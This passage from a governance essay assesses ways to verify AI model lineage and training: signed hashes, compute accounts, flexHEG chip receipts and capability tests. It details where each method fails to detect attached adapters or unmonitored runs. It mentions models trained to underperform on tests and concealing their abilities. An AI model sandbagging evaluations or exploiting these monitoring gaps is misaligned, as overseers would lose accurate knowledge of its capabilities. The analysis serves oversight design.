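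Signing also has to cover everything the system loads, since the base model's hash stays the same when a developer attaches an adapter at run time. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside a processor, could help. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that such an environment keeps a running hash of the code and data loaded into it, and that the processor signs a report outsiders can check. Loading the adapter inside the protected area changes the hash. The report is only as reliable as the chip maker's security and the list of approved hashes, and it wouldn't show a planner that sends requests from another computer.

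Developers might object that every compressed copy and minor update would need new paperwork. Signing a record takes less than half a second, but finding out what to sign can take much longer, especially if the parents came from other people.

### Adding up the compute of all parents

Compute accounts follow the same lineage but record operations. Let R(m) be the set of all training runs that contributed to model m, including those behind its parents and their parents, and let cᵣ be the operations used in run r. The total is

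C(m) = Σ cᵣ, for every run r in R(m).

R(m) is a set, so each run counts once, even if several merged experts share a base. Whoever writes the rule decides whether R(m) includes the training of a distillation teacher.

Much of the raw information already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies cloud companies' records of chip types and chip-hours as usable today, although these records don't cover computing on a developer's own premises or track work that moves between providers. The arithmetic is trivial, but as with other lineage records, it is hard to get the figures for parents that someone else trained.

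As the earlier examples showed, a small agentic adapter barely changes a single compute total. Dividing the account by type of training would solve this problem. For the adapter on the trillion-weight base, the entry for agentic reinforcement learning would go from zero to 1.8 × 10²³ operations, and a rule could require a new review whenever that entry became nonzero. Supervised training on agentic examples would need its own entry.

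Even a divided account misses some sources of capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways in which a compute threshold can miss capability: later fine-tuning, reuse of another model through methods such as distillation, enlarging a model after its first training run, and using more compute when the model is in use. Adding up the compute of all parents and teachers covers the first three, but not the compute a system uses after deployment or a side model that has a separate account.

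### Hardware records that cover small runs

The tamper-proof chips described at the start, which Petrie and colleagues call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would produce the accounts automatically. The second processor in each enclosure would sign a "receipt" for each piece of work. The receipt would identify the inputs, the processing and the computing used, and stay attached to the result. Other processors could trace a finished model's receipts back to random starting weights and add up the computing they record.

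A merge is a computation with inputs, so its receipt would link the new weights to both parents even if the developer didn't mention them. The chips could also block a merge that took the total above a limit. If one parent came from outside the system and had no receipts, the chips could at least record that an input's origin was unknown.

The designers also want to prove that something did not happen. They call the method compute accounting: the operator produces receipts for all the work on a group of chips and shows that this work and the idle time fill the chips' whole capacity. In terms of time,

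unexplained time = total chip time − time in recorded work − recorded idle time.

If none of the recorded work is agentic training and the unexplained time is too short for an agentic training run, no such run took place on those chips.

To rule out small runs, the accounts must cover nearly all chip time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If 1% of that time is unexplained, the missing 72,000 chip-hours would be enough for 72 runs the size of Wu and colleagues' agent expert, which took 997 chip-hours. To rule out even one such run, the operator would have to account for all but about 0.014% of the time. The proof also applies only to the chips in the group, so it can't show that nobody trained an adapter elsewhere.

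The inspector must also know what kind of work each receipt represents. Petrie and colleagues think receipts could in principle reveal that a developer used reinforcement learning, but note that knowing this alone may not be very useful. They think verifying what goals a developer trained a model to pursue is an open problem, particularly without exposing private information.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a less detailed method, workload classification. Software uses measurements such as how heavily the chips work and how they communicate to separate AI from other computing and to tell pre-training, later training and deployment apart. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but researchers haven't systematically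 tested them against operators who try to disguise their work. Spreading work over several providers also makes it harder to classify.

Detecting agentic training would be harder than detecting AI training in general, because an agent spends much of its training generating attempts, which may look like ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were agentic training, even a classifier with 95% accuracy would wrongly flag 495 jobs while correctly flagging 95. Its flags could help inspectors choose which jobs to examine, but wouldn't be enough to prove a violation.

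FlexHEGs are far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes their claims as technically plausible but without a working prototype. For chip-based metering more generally, it cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. One metering design would take up less than 1% of an H100 chip's area, but nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through a second processor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which favours hardware-based governance over restricting open models, acknowledges that most hardware doesn't yet support the full version.

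Some existing chips have trusted execution environments that can verify work on a single chip, but support for large clusters has lagged. A small adapter training run is therefore easier to verify than a frontier training run, provided that the base model fits on one chip.

The designers of flexHEGs raise the most serious doubt about using them for small runs. They expect the system to govern only the most compute-intensive AI, because determined people will always find some unmonitored chips, and they call restrictions on small-scale computation "largely futile". They also acknowledge that people could fine-tune or combine weights after moving them off the monitored chips, so they propose conservative limits on which weights may leave. If a powerful base model could run only on flexHEG chips, anyone adding an outside adapter to it would have to do so on those chips.

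That answer could work for a closed model, but not for one whose weights are already public. Petrie and colleagues also think that combining released weights is unlikely to add more capability than about ten times the compute would. That judgement is about general capability, and it may be too reassuring for a rule under which a modest gain in autonomy moves a model into a stricter category.

### Testing the deployed system

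An inspector can test for agentic skill without tracing where it came from. With every adapter, planner and adviser attached as in normal use, the inspector gives the system a set of tools and long tasks and measures how often it succeeds. A new part or a new set of tools would trigger another test. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) makes the related point that knowing an AI agent runs on verified hardware isn't enough without separate evidence of its capabilities.

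Tests of this kind are already common, as the scores on AppWorld, SWE-Bench and OSWorld in earlier sections show. Petrie and colleagues describe a prototype for running them, built with existing confidential computing, that hides the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer, so that both learn only the result. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train the model to fail them.

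A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A system that fails 100 independent attempts could still have a true success rate of around 3%, because a system with that rate would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. This is another reason to give a base model many attempts and perhaps some light fine-tuning.

The number of possible systems can also grow quickly. If a server uses at most one of four adapters at a time, there are five arrangements to test, including the base model with no adapter. If it can combine 20 adapters freely, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million. An authority could reduce the number of tests needed by approving particular combinations and requiring a test before a developer uses a new one.

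Secret questions don't fully solve the problem of models trained to underperform. Petrie and colleagues suggest that hardware records could help show that no such training took place, but they expect this to be very difficult to do while preserving privacy.

### The five designs and the four routes

The table assumes each design works as intended. "Sees" means the inspector would notice the added part or its skill even if the developer didn't report it. "If reported" means the design depends on an honest and complete report.

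| Design | Adapter folded in | Task vector added | Experts merged | Part attached at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage record | If reported | If reported | If reported | If reported |
| Signed claims | Sees a changed file; source if reported | Sees a changed file; source if reported | Sees a changed file; source if reported | If reported |
| Summed compute accounts | If reported | If reported | If reported | Cannot see if each model has its own account |
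| Hardware records | Sees on monitored chips | Sees on monitored chips | Sees on monitored chips | Sees parts on monitored chips; cannot see others |
| Tests of the deployed system | Sees the skill, not its source | Sees the skill, not its source | Sees the skill, not its source | If reported |

Parts attached at run time are the hardest for a declaration to cover because no file has to contain the whole system. FlexHEG chips would have the same problem, since a chip can't easily detect whether the network it runs is a complete system or one module of a larger one. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an authenticated connection between a human user and the model, so that a developer couldn't pass off another model's output as a person's request. But this requirement would also affect the many ordinary programs that send requests to models.

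### Would the rules overwhelm open-model developers?

Sharing and combining models is routine. Erfan and colleagues counted 2.94 million public models on Hugging Face, including about 1.15 million created in 2025, or more than 3,000 a day. Many come from individuals or small groups, who can merge two adapters in minutes but may have no way to learn how other people trained them.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey in which only about a third of respondents traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. The main barriers were undocumented base models and information scattered over several platforms. One model producer called the AI supply chain "so opaque that we often don't even know what is in the base models". Requiring a full history from the last person in the chain could make that person responsible for everyone else's omissions. It might also favor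 large companies, which can hire staff to handle the forms, and push small developers out.

Supporters of lineage records can reply that each developer would need to name only a model's immediate parents and their hashes, because these short records could be linked to give the whole history. Merging software already has the list of files it combined, so it could fill in most of the form. Ajibode and colleagues also suggest that platforms could propose missing entries when a developer uploads a model. These measures would help with new models, but they can't recover the history of older ones whose makers kept no records.

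Exempting additions to weak base models would reduce the burden further, sparing many hobbyists while still requiring a declaration for a small adapter on a very capable base. An exemption for every small training run would also reduce the burden, but it would leave out most of the adapters that the record is meant to include.

### Can inspectors handle so many small runs?

Collecting the records would be easy, since one computer could produce 1.15 million of them in a little over five days at 0.4 seconds each. But reading each one for ten minutes would take about 190,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly a hundred people. The 1.15 million records include image and speech models and many others with no connection to agents, but they leave out private models.

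Universal records would be useful even if they formed a vast archive that nobody read through, as critics could fairly expect. An inspector could search them by base model, type of training or reward. When a deployed system caused concern, its record would be available, so nobody would have to reconstruct its history. For this purpose, accurate answers to a few questions would be more useful than a long form full of empty fields.

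### Can training data stay confidential?

A dataset may contain personal information, material under contract, or examples that were very expensive to produce. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes that records contain dataset identifiers and cryptographic links instead of the data. The developer can later show the dataset to an auditor, who can check that its hash matches the record.

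A hash protects the data, but an inspector can't tell from it whether a dataset contains cooking recipes or records of agents at work. The declaration would also need to state plainly whether the training included multi-step tasks, tool use or rewards for completing such tasks, and someone would have to be able to check that statement.

Each way of checking has drawbacks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several methods. Zero-knowledge proofs let anyone confirm a claim without seeing the private information behind it, but they take a lot of computing. Trusted execution environments are faster but require trust in the chip maker. Repeating parts of the training takes little computing but gives only statistical evidence. Petrie and colleagues also describe a low-technology option, in which an inspector views the records in a controlled room and takes away only what they can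 remember.

Companies reasonably worry that even a list of parents would reveal which model a product relies on or who supplied its parts. A regulator could keep the list private and publish only whether it is complete. The identities of the parents and the type of training matter more for tracing composition than the individual training examples, so much of the training data could stay secret in routine cases.

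### Do capability tests make declarations unnecessary?

If a rule is meant to limit what AI systems can do, it seems sensible to test their capabilities directly. Tests apply equally to systems built through imitation, reinforcement learning, merging or distillation, and they avoid disputes over whether an adapter counts as part of a model. A declaration can be accurate and still mislead, for example by correctly reporting that a base model had no agentic training when the model can already act fairly well. On this view, a developer should be free to use any method as long as the finished system passes.

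An inspector has to know which system will be deployed. If the developer submits the base file 3f9c alone and later serves it with the adapter b07e, even a perfect test of the base will produce the wrong result for the service. A lineage record that includes both files would identify the system to test and show when it changed. It could also give the inspector reason to doubt a poor score, because a model that has had extensive agentic training but fails every simple task may be concealing what it can do.

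A good test result is stronger evidence of agentic skill than any description of the training, but a declaration is more useful for finding the right parts, choosing suitable tests and deciding when to repeat them. The declaration must cover the parts that the developer adds after the base model's training ends, though it doesn't need to list every training detail.
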